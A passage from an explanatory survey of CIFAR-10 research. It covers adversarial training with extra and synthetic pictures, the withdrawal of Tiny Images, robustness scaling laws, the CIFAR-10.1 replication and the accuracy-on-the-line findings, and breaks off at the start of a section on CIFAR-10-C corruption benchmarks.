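4. A second network, which had learned only from CIFAR-10 and was 96.0% accurate on its test pictures, gave each of the 500,000 pictures a pseudo-label.
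5. They trained the final network adversarially with TRADES, drawing half of every batch from CIFAR-10 and half from the new pictures.

Step 2 removed more pictures than necessary. It discarded about a sixth of the collection to protect 10,000 test pictures, probably because plain or blurry pictures are close to many others in pixel distance. It may also have missed some near-duplicates of test pictures, because pixel distance doesn't detect shifted or cropped copies, as the duplicates in CIFAR-10 itself had shown. The group didn't measure how much any remaining near-duplicates might have raised the score.

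| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES network released by its designers, no extra pictures | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, slightly smaller network, no extra pictures, stopped early | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| TRADES, the same smaller network, 500,000 extra pictures | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training, 500,000 extra pictures | 96.4% | 0% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both use a network of the same size. The extra pictures raised robust accuracy by about eight points and clean accuracy by about five, whereas most changes that improve one make the other worse. The last row shows that extra pictures don't improve robustness unless the training includes attacks.

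Part of the gain came from less overfitting. Without extra pictures, robust accuracy fell towards the end of training while clean accuracy continued to rise, which is why the network in the second row needed early stopping. Robust accuracy did not fall in this way with the extra pictures.

Carmon and colleagues then varied the extra pictures to find out what mattered:

- **Relevance.** Random tiny images added almost nothing. A mixture with about 80% relevant pictures was nearly as good as the full selection.
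- **Labels.** On SVHN with a budget of 4/255, 531,000 extra pictures raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and to 86.4% with the true labels.
- **Quantity.** The first 100,000 extra pictures provided about half the gain from 500,000.

Random pictures did not help, which suggests that extra pictures do more than make memorisation harder. The selected pictures helped even though many of those chosen as frogs or deer showed neither animal. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), which appeared at about the same time, reached similar conclusions. It reported that adding pictures from Tiny Images beat the previous best result by four points, and that unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones did.

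In October 2020, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* repeated the selection at several sizes. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra pictures raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but a million did no better than 500,000, because the pictures further down the ranking were less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class. The makers of Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection before the paper appeared.

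### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Tiny Images was withdrawn after Prabhu and Birhane published an audit of large picture collections in June 2020. Most of the audit concerned ImageNet, and only a short passage and one figure covered Tiny Images. Torralba's group had taken their nouns from WordNet without removing the insults, so the collection had categories named after racial and sexist slurs. Prabhu and Birhane counted the pictures in some of these categories and showed examples from one. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the same racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

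Prabhu and Birhane also objected to the lack of consent. Torralba's own group estimated that 23% of the pictures contain people, and nobody had asked them for permission. Before the withdrawal, Prabhu and Birhane had suggested that the group vet its labels for people, as ImageNet's creators had done. ImageNet's creators had judged only 158 of their 2,832 categories of people fit to keep.

The Register, a technology news site, contacted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about the collection at the end of June. MIT took it offline, and on 29 June Torralba, Fergus and Freeman published a letter apologising and explaining that the offensive categories came from automated collection based on WordNet's nouns. They wrote that such material drives away people the field is trying to include and contributes to harmful biases in systems trained on it. They withdrew the collection permanently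 and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

They explained why they would not clean up the collection in the letter, part of which is quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020). The 80 million pictures were so small that people can have difficulty recognising what they show, so inspection by hand, "even if feasible", could not guarantee that every offensive picture would be found. Torralba had sounded less final in speaking to The Register. He admitted that the group should have screened the pictures by hand and said that the collection was offline "so that the offending images and categories can be removed".

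The letter is right that inspection could not guarantee a clean dataset, but a large improvement was possible. Checking 79 million pictures at one second each would take about eleven years of full-time work, which a paid team could have shared. One person could read the 75,062 nouns in a few weeks, and deleting the slurs would have removed the categories that Prabhu and Birhane exposed. Offensive pictures under harmless nouns would have remained, and a checker would have missed some of them at 32 by 32 pixels.

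*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that, by the letter's reasoning, the only remedy is to withdraw a whole collection as soon as someone finds a few bad pictures in it, if nobody can find them all. By that standard, hardly any collection gathered automatically from the web could stay online.

### What happened to the copies

Taking a dataset offline does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three collections of faces or people: Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. It found that derived datasets, trained models and unclear licences can all create further ethical problems. DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, went offline in June 2019. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being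 widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 later papers that used it, many from the field's leading conferences.

This study mentions Tiny Images only as another withdrawn dataset, though some later work cites it as if it had covered Tiny Images. The 135 papers therefore suggest what may happen after such a withdrawal, but they don't show how many papers went on using Tiny Images. At least one robustness paper, *Uncovering the Limits*, did so more than three months after the letter. It reported results with the 500,000 pictures that Carmon's group had released in 2019 and with new selections from the full collection. The CIFAR sets remained online, and researchers have generally not treated the request to delete Tiny Images as applying to CIFAR.

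### Should CIFAR-10 go too?

Prabhu and Birhane give a reason to retire CIFAR-10 as well. They compare models trained on tainted data to jewellery made with blood diamonds, because anything built from the data shares in the original wrong. On this view, careful relabelling doesn't help, because the pictures still come from people who never agreed to their use.

CIFAR-10 has also become harder to check and repair, because anyone who honours the request to delete Tiny Images can no longer trace CIFAR-10's pictures back to that collection or draw replacements from it.

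One argument for keeping CIFAR-10 is that the slurs were in the labels of Tiny Images, while CIFAR-10 has ten labels for animals and vehicles, and people checked every picture. It is also small enough to inspect again, since looking at all 60,000 pictures for one second each would take about 17 hours. If CIFAR-10 were retired, researchers would also lose their comparisons with nearly a decade of published defences.

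The auditors, Birhane and Prabhu, later had doubts about withdrawing datasets. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), they and a third researcher audited LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures, and wrote that closing a dataset after such an audit is often a step backwards because it does little about the underlying problems.

The case for retirement seems considerably stronger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. Five of CIFAR-100's classes are kinds of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), so 3,000 of its pictures were chosen because they show a person. People appear in CIFAR-10 only by accident, for example on a horse, so the argument from consent applies to far fewer of its pictures.

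### Synthetic pictures

Image generators let researchers get more training pictures without Tiny Images. The usual kind is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Researchers train one on CIFAR-10's training pictures, use it to produce millions of new ones, and use these for adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed that large synthetic sets improve robustness. Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that better generators improve it further, and their network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. By then, synthetic sets had grown to 50 million pictures.

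Generated pictures can improve robustness even when the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, with no other pictures of frogs to learn from. A plausible explanation is that a network can memorise how to resist attacks on 50,000 pictures but not on 50 million, so it has to learn something more general. The generator also has built-in assumptions about how pictures vary, and the classifier picks these up from the new pictures.

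The generator presumably also passes on CIFAR-10's flaws, such as its large share of stealth aircraft. Synthetic pictures still depend on photographs from Tiny Images, although researchers no longer need the collection itself.

### How far more pictures can go

Once researchers could make as many pictures as they liked, computation became the main limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how robust a network can become with a given amount of computation. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures from seven generator settings. They measured the quality of the pictures by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real pictures and is zero if they match. The FID ranged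 from 35.5 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best.

They then looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the number of pictures. Writing $F$ for the FID, their main formula comes to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of pictures grows. The third is a floor that remains however large both become. Poor pictures raise the second and third terms. At $F = 0$, the formula describes an unlimited supply of pictures as good as CIFAR-10's own.

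The group first used 40 training runs with the best generator to fit every constant in the formula except $\zeta$ and $\eta$, then fitted those two using runs with three other settings. The formula also predicted the loss for two settings not used in the fit.

Training took about $7{,}822 \times N \times D$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $6 \times N \times D$ for a language model. Part of the difference comes from attacking every training picture in ten steps, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation. Most of the remaining difference arises because an image network applies each weight at many places in the picture.

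For a fixed number of operations $C$, the formula gives the best network size and number of pictures:

$$N^* \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The fitted exponents were 0.48 and 0.52. Someone with four times as much computation should therefore roughly double both the size of the network and the number of pictures.

By this rule, the network from Wang's group was too large and had seen too few pictures. Bartoldson's group used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it scored 71.59%, almost a point higher. They then trained a much larger network on 500 million pictures, counting repeats. These included 300 million different synthetic pictures, with one real picture for every seven synthetic ones. This network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, three points above Wang's, and 93.68%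 on clean pictures. Another network, trained on synthetic pictures alone, scored 71.7%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on showing the classifier real photographs directly.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic pictures. The group estimated that people also score about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. This is nearly a billion times as many operations as the record network needed, which was a little over $10^{21}$.

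The details of such a long extrapolation deserve little trust. A second version of the formula gave a floor of 0.52 in the loss, against 0.48 in the first, but both were fitted to the same kind of network and training method. The floor may partly reflect the limits of that method. A better method could have a lower floor or reach the same accuracy with far less computation, and Bartoldson's group called for better algorithms and architectures. The prediction is much stronger evidence that more computation alone won't bring the 2024 method near 90% than that better methods can't get there.

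### Pictures that people also get wrong

Some of the remaining errors may not reflect a flaw in the network, because people may not recognise the attacked pictures either. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had caused their best network to misclassify.

Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process pictures, labelled the attacked version of each picture and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the clean versions. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, roughly a quarter less than for the clean ones. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked pictures correctly.

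The group counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 invalid. In 39% of the invalid ones, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and many of these pictures clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The others no longer showed anything recognisable.

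Such pictures should become more common as defences improve. An ordinary network changes its answer because of faint patterns that mean nothing to people. A robust network ignores most of these patterns, so an attacker who wants it to mistake a deer for a horse has to make the deer look more like a horse, and people may then see a horse too. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) had already found, using larger pictures, that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

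If the three people had labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, very close to the plateau in the scaling law. Bartoldson's group took this as support for the predicted limit. The match could easily be a coincidence, though, because the attacks were designed to fool a network. Attacks designed to fool the three people would probably have lowered their score further.

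Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score:

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = 79.49\%$$

This figure is too high, because the group looked for invalid pictures only among the network's failures. An attacker could presumably have made some of the other 7,371 pictures unrecognisable to people as well, but those still count as successes. Leaving them out too would lower the score to 77.7% if they made up a tenth of the 7,371, and back to 73.7% if they made up about 28%, the same share as among the failures. The fair figure is probably somewhere in between.

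The study also had only three participants, who knew what it was meant to test. The group put some of the pictures into a public online quiz so that others could add their answers. They propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark, but a fixed list would suit only the network it came from, because an attack on a different network changes each picture differently. In the longer term, they want to redefine an attack to allow only changes that still let people see the original object. This definition is harder to standardise than a limit on pixel values, because applying it requires asking people what they see or finding a reliable substitute for their answers.

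Invalid pictures may also harm training. Bartoldson's group found in preliminary tests that the attacks used in adversarial training produce them too. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into one that people would call a deer, adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "horse". This could explain some of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose, and a weaker attack on the most easily altered training pictures might recover part of it.

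## CIFAR-10.1: a second test set drawn from the same source

Almost every CIFAR-10 score, clean or robust, comes from the same 10,000 test pictures. Since 2009, researchers have chosen network designs and training settings by how well they did on those pictures. As a result, the best networks could do better on these pictures than on others of the same kind, even though they never trained on them. This is called test-set overfitting. In 2018, Recht and colleagues looked for it by making a new test set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, from the same source and by the same rules.

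### Repeating the 2009 selection

The group kept the 25 most common of the Tiny Images nouns they had traced in each class, which together supply more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and gave each noun the same share of the new set as of the old one. Stealth bombers, for example, make up the same share of the airplanes in both sets. The group left out rarer nouns because training on CIFAR-10 would have done little to teach networks to recognize them, and including them might have made the new set harder for that reason alone.

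Two members of the group then divided the work as the students and researchers had done in 2009. For each noun, the first looked at the existing CIFAR-10 pictures and chose similar ones from what remained in Tiny Images, following the original instruction sheet. This produced about 9,000 candidates. The second removed every picture that seemed unclear or broke the rules. The group then drew a random sample with the right mix of nouns and checked each picture's ten nearest neighbours by eye, replacing any picture that had a near-duplicate in the sample or in CIFAR-10. The group kept the finished set to about 2,000 pictures, partly because good pictures were running out for some nouns and a larger set might have forced them to accept doubtful ones.

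The researchers ran no classifiers on the new images until the set was complete. If they had seen the classifiers' predictions earlier, they could have unintentionally favoured easy or hard images.

### Thirty networks on a straight line

The group tested 30 classifiers, nearly all using code that others had already published. Every one was less accurate on the new pictures. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two widely used types of network, fell from about 93% to about 85%. The best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, and AlexNet, the weakest, fell from 82.0% to 68.9%. The ranking hardly changed, with no network moving more than four places.

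A straight line describes the results well:

$$\text{new} = 1.62 \times \text{original} - 65.51$$

with both accuracies in percent. For a network at 95%, it predicts 1.62 × 95 − 65.51 = 88.4%, and the one network in the test with exactly that score got 88.5%. The line is easier to interpret in terms of errors. Subtracting both sides from 100 gives

$$\text{new error} = 1.62 \times \text{original error} + 3.5$$

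so each error on the old set corresponds to 1.62 on the new one, plus a fixed 3.5 points that even a perfect score on the old set would not remove.

Some changes that helped slightly on the original test set helped much more on the new one. Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training picture, raised one network's score by 0.12 points on the original set and by about 1.5 points on the new one.

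### Why a straight line?

Recht's group offered a simple model in which both test sets mix the same two groups of pictures, easy and hard, in different proportions. A network has accuracy $a$ on the easy pictures, and its error rate on the hard ones is $\kappa$ times as high, so its accuracy there is $1-\kappa(1-a)$. If the old set has shares $p_1$ of easy and $p_2$ of hard pictures, then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} = p_1 a + p_2\big(1-\kappa(1-a)\big) = \beta a + \gamma$$

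with $\beta = p_1+\kappa p_2$ and $\gamma = p_2(1-\kappa)$. The new set has shares $q_1$ and $q_2$, which give $\beta'$ and $\gamma'$ in the same way. Solving the first equation for $a$ and putting the result into the second gives

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} + \Big(\gamma' - \frac{\beta'}{\beta}\gamma\Big)$$

The last line of the derivation in the 2018 paper leaves out the constant in brackets. Without it, a slope of 1.62 would give a network with 95% accuracy a predicted accuracy of 154%.

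If hard pictures have ten times the error rate of easy ones and make up 10% of the old set and 23% of the new one, then $\beta = 1.9$ and $\beta' = 3.07$, and the slope is 1.62, as observed. A modest increase in the share of hard pictures can therefore lower every network's accuracy substantially without changing the networks' ranking.

This model does not match the fitted constant. Since $\beta+\gamma = 1$ and $\beta'+\gamma' = 1$, its constant always equals one minus the slope, which gives −62% here instead of the fitted −65.5%. Under the model, every network's errors should therefore grow by the same factor, but in the experiment they grew by a factor of 1.7 for AlexNet and about 3 for some of the best networks. The group presented the model only as an illustration of how a line could arise.

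They replaced it a year later. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the CIFAR-10 test to 34 classifiers, for which the slope was 1.69, and described each picture by a difficulty $\tau$ and each network by a skill $s$. The network labels the picture correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy on the whole set is

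$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, turns accuracy back into a quantity that rises in a straight line with skill. Two test sets with different difficulties then give

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) + v$$

where $u$ depends on how widely difficulty varies in each set and $v$ on how much harder the new set is on average. If difficulty varies equally in both, $u$ is 1 and every network loses the same amount on the probit scale. The published scores come close to this:

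| Classifier | Original | New | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| WRN-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

All 34 classifiers drop by between 0.4 and 0.6 on the probit scale. The better networks lose fewer percentage points mainly because their accuracy is closer to 100%, where the same probit drop corresponds to a smaller change in accuracy.

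### What could have caused the drop

The group tested several ordinary explanations, mostly on a VGG network that had fallen by 8.3 points.

| Possible cause | How the group checked it | How much it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| luck in drawing 2,000 pictures | 95% margin of error | about 1.2 points |
| near-duplicates in the old test set | recalculated the old score without them | 0.6 points |
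| training settings chosen for the old test set | searched for better settings on the new one | 0.6 points |
| new pictures unlike the training pictures | added half of the new set to the training set and tested on the rest | 0.2 to 0.5 points |
| too few ships in the new set | built a version with equal classes | about 0.3 points for weaker networks, none for the best |

Even at their largest, these figures add up to about 3 points. The near-duplicate figure assumes that a network with 93% accuracy labels every near-duplicate correctly, which leaves it with 92.4% accuracy on the other pictures. The figure for training settings is probably too high, because the best of many settings tested on 2,000 pictures will look a little better by chance.

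The retraining test is less informative than the others. About 1,000 new pictures are only 2% of the enlarged training set, so a network might fail to learn from them even if they differed from the old ones in some consistent way. In a separate test in 2019, the group looked for such a difference directly by training networks to tell old test pictures from new ones. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The networks had only 3,200 pictures to learn from, but an obvious difference in colour or sharpness would probably have shown up.

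That leaves the possibility that the new pictures are harder. The group looked at those that no network had labelled correctly and found that people could recognise all of them. Those people had also made the set, so the group then asked nine graduate students to label the pictures that were hardest for networks to label, 500 from the old set and 115 from the new one. The students did not know which set each picture came from. They averaged 77% on the old pictures and 78% on the new ones.

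This suggests that the new set is harder for networks but not for people. The evidence is limited, though, because 115 pictures leave a margin of error of several percentage points and make up only about 6% of the new set. VGG mislabelled 15% of the new set, so many of its mistakes were on pictures that the students never saw.

### Was it test-set overfitting?

The 2019 paper splits the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

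$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the larger supplies of pictures they were drawn from. The first part is test-set overfitting. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the two supplies. The third is luck in drawing the new set, which the margin of error shows is small.

The newest networks lost the fewest points. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, since they followed the longest series of choices guided by the original test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that years of competition on the same test images had produced real progress, and that the drop came mainly from a small distribution shift they failed to avoid.

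The slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks. On any harder test set, networks with accuracy near 100% lose fewer points than the rest, so a slope above 1 could appear even if there were a little overfitting. The probit scale largely removes this effect, and on that scale the newest network still loses no more than the old random-features method.

Cross-validation gives further evidence against overfitting to the test set. The group took a fifth of the training pictures as a new test set, trained on everything else, including the old test set, and repeated this for each fifth. VGG scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.6% on the original test pictures, and two better networks also did at least as well as before. If researchers had fitted these networks to the original 10,000 test pictures, the networks should have done worse on other CIFAR-10 pictures.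 The result also counts against a form of overfitting in which every network loses about the same amount, which the group could not exclude from the line alone. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers may have used parts of the training set to make some of the same choices.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why overfitting might be so mild. The first is that researchers mostly build on a method only when it clearly beats earlier ones, so they take little information from the test set. The second is that the networks they compare are fairly similar and make many of the same mistakes, which leaves few chances to pick one that does well on the test set only by luck. The experiments don't support one reason over the other.

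### ImageNetV2 and the effect of choosing pictures

CIFAR-10 networks learn from a small and narrow set of pictures, so the drop might have been peculiar to them. To find out, Recht's group also built a new test set for ImageNet, now called ImageNetV2, with ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the fitted line was

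$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2$$

ImageNet's makers had paid online workers to select the pictures that showed a given class. Recht's group did the same and recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it. They then built three versions of the new test set from the same candidates. The first matched the selection frequencies of the original pictures, the second accepted pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7, and the third took the ten most-selected pictures in each class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first version than on the original test set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third.

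All three versions had correct labels, and the 14-point difference between them was about as large as the range among all networks newer than AlexNet. A similar cause is therefore plausible for CIFAR-10.1. If the two people who chose its pictures were only slightly more willing than the 2009 students to accept a cat photographed from an awkward angle, that might account for much of the drop.

The matched version's average selection frequency was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original pictures. This is puzzling because, by this measure, the matched version should have been slightly easier.

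Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to the small number of workers who had judged each picture, often only about ten. They compare it to having a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads ten times in a row. Anyone who matches coins by the results of ten flips will count that coin as rigged, and only further flips will reveal the mistake.

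The candidates for ImageNetV2 came from an unfiltered web search, so most were worse than the original ImageNet pictures. A candidate that nine out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to owe that result to chance than an original picture with the same result. Using a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues calculated that matching with $n$ workers per picture leaves a share $(\alpha+\beta)/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the new set no better than the unfiltered candidates, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the candidates' quality varies. In their example, both are 2, so ten workers would leave 29% of the set effectively unfiltered.

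They then had 40 new workers judge each picture in both sets. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. Adjusting for this difference reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and correcting for the noise that remains with 40 workers reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. Rebuilding the set with five of the original judgements per picture instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14, which supported the explanation.

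The correction also affects the argument about overfitting. It lowered the ImageNet slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. The slope therefore no longer shows that newer networks gain more on the new pictures than on the old, but it doesn't show overfitting either.

This objection does not apply directly to CIFAR-10.1, because Recht's group matched pictures by noun, and each picture's noun was known exactly. But a related problem may apply. The students in 2009 had already gone through the search results for each class, so some of the pictures left in Tiny Images were probably ones a student had rejected. Engstrom and colleagues describe a similar effect for ImageNet, where two sets of workers screened the original pictures but only one screened the new ones.

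### CIFAR-10.2

*CIFAR 10.2* (Lu, Nott and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second reproduction, with 2,000 test pictures and, unlike CIFAR-10.1, its own training set of 10,000, which is available online. Networks' accuracy is about ten points lower on it than on CIFAR-10. *Deephys* (2023), which examines what single units inside a network respond to, found that they respond to nearly the same things in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but that CIFAR-10.2 has many more mislabelled and difficult pictures. At least part of the drop therefore comes from the new pictures rather than from weaknesses in the networks.

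In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examine whether networks lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 because its pictures are harder or because the networks are fitted too closely to the original ones. They tested networks trained only on ImageNet, which covers CIFAR-10's classes, on both sets without further training. These networks were not fitted to the original CIFAR-10 pictures, so any drop in their accuracy must come from the difficulty of the new ones. They lost less accuracy than networks trained on CIFAR-10 but still lost some, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

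### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested whether the linear trend was specific to replicated test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and compared their accuracy on the usual test set and on other data. On the probit scale, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation between models on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.2. The fit was almost as close on STL-10 and CINIC-10, whose images come from another source (99.5% and 99.1%), and on satellite images from later years (98.4%). Models that differed in network size, length of training or number of training images fell at different points along the same line.

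There were exceptions:

- **Tissue samples from a new hospital.** Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on the new one.
- **Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10.** With plain random noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation.
- **Wildlife cameras in new places.** Networks that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others, and with another division of the data the relationship was less regular.

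To explain when a line appears, Miller and colleagues analysed linear classifiers in the Gaussian model that Schmidt's group had used, with noise of size $\sigma$ around each class's typical picture. The shift multiplies the typical pictures by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and moves the typical pictures a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

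$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a picture. The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, because a random direction among thousands is nearly at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on. For a tiny image, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is only 0.05.

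The theorem explains why the points lie on a line, but it is less accurate about the line's position. Its predicted line has no constant term, which implies that good classifiers lose more on the probit scale than poor ones, whereas on CIFAR-10.1 they all lose about the same. The theorem did lead to one successful prediction, that the points should stay close to a line under added noise if the noise varies across pixels in the same pattern as the pictures. When Miller and colleagues gave their noise this pattern, the share of variation that the line explained rose from 44% to 93%.

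The proof also requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the direction that most increases a particular classifier's error. Two networks with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ enormously in robust accuracy, although their scores on CIFAR-10.1 would be close.

### Adversarially trained networks on the new pictures

In 2019, Recht's group tested whether adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist the worst small changes to its input, also makes it less sensitive to accidental differences between two test sets. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell almost exactly on the line relating the other networks' accuracies on the two sets, so adversarial training neither helped nor hurt beyond its effect on clean accuracy.

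That effect is large. The 2019 line predicts about 75% accuracy on the new pictures for a network with 87.3% clean accuracy, and about 88% for an ordinary network with 95%. Someone who expects new pictures but no attacker would therefore do better with the ordinary network. The test covers one network and only unaltered pictures, so it does not show how much robust accuracy would fall on CIFAR-10.1.

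### When the line breaks

If the line always held, researchers could improve accuracy on unfamiliar data just by raising it on the usual test set. They could also predict the new accuracy without labelling new pictures. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) showed that, where accuracies follow a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels.

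Spurious correlations are the main threat to the linear relationship between accuracy on the usual test set and accuracy on new data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and may then label any animal on grass a cow. This raises its accuracy on the usual test set but lowers it on pictures of cows on sand. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that, with such correlations, the plotted points form a moon-shaped band instead of a line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relationship reversed on a coloured version of MNIST in which colour partly gave away the label. When many training labels were also wrong, models with higher accuracy on the usual data did worse on the new data. The reversal disappeared if training stopped before the models had memorised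 the wrong labels.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is so common because popular test sets rarely include shifts of this kind. A model's shortcuts still work on these sets, so testing on them can't show whether the model relies on shortcuts. CIFAR-10.1 is such a set almost by design, because its makers matched CIFAR-10's mix of nouns as closely as they could. If CIFAR-10 networks recognise airplanes partly by blue sky, the new airplanes will probably have blue sky too. A small drop on CIFAR-10.1 is therefore weak evidence that a network would still do well if the surroundings changed.

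A line drawn for a whole test set can also hide failures on parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of pictures on which the line does not hold. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that, for chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at a second, although their average there looked good. A search for exceptions will always turn up a few by chance, so such a group is convincing only if the line also fails on it for models that were not used in the search. The groups OODSelect found are more convincing because they make sense to people, which chance exceptions usually would not.

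*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) suggests a stricter way to compare unfamiliar test sets, using language models. It removes what the usual score already predicts, then tests whether models that do better than predicted on one new set also do so on another. CIFAR-10.1 leaves very little to compare, because the score on the original test set already accounts for 99.5% of the variation between models.

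## CIFAR-10-C: noise, blur and weather added by computer

The pictures in CIFAR-10.1 are as clean as those in CIFAR-10, but cameras in ordinary use also take pictures in fog, in poor light or out of focus. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a standard test for such damage. They wrote programs that imitate 15 kinds of it:

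| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. Every picture therefore has 75 damaged versions, which makes 750,000 pictures in all. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller edition of the main set, ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to ImageNet's validation pictures.

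Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. Earlier experiments had shown that a network trained on one kind of blur often fails on another, so a network trained on all 15 would look more robust to new corruptions than it is. They allowed other distortions in training and supplied four extra corruptions for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

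### Mean corruption error

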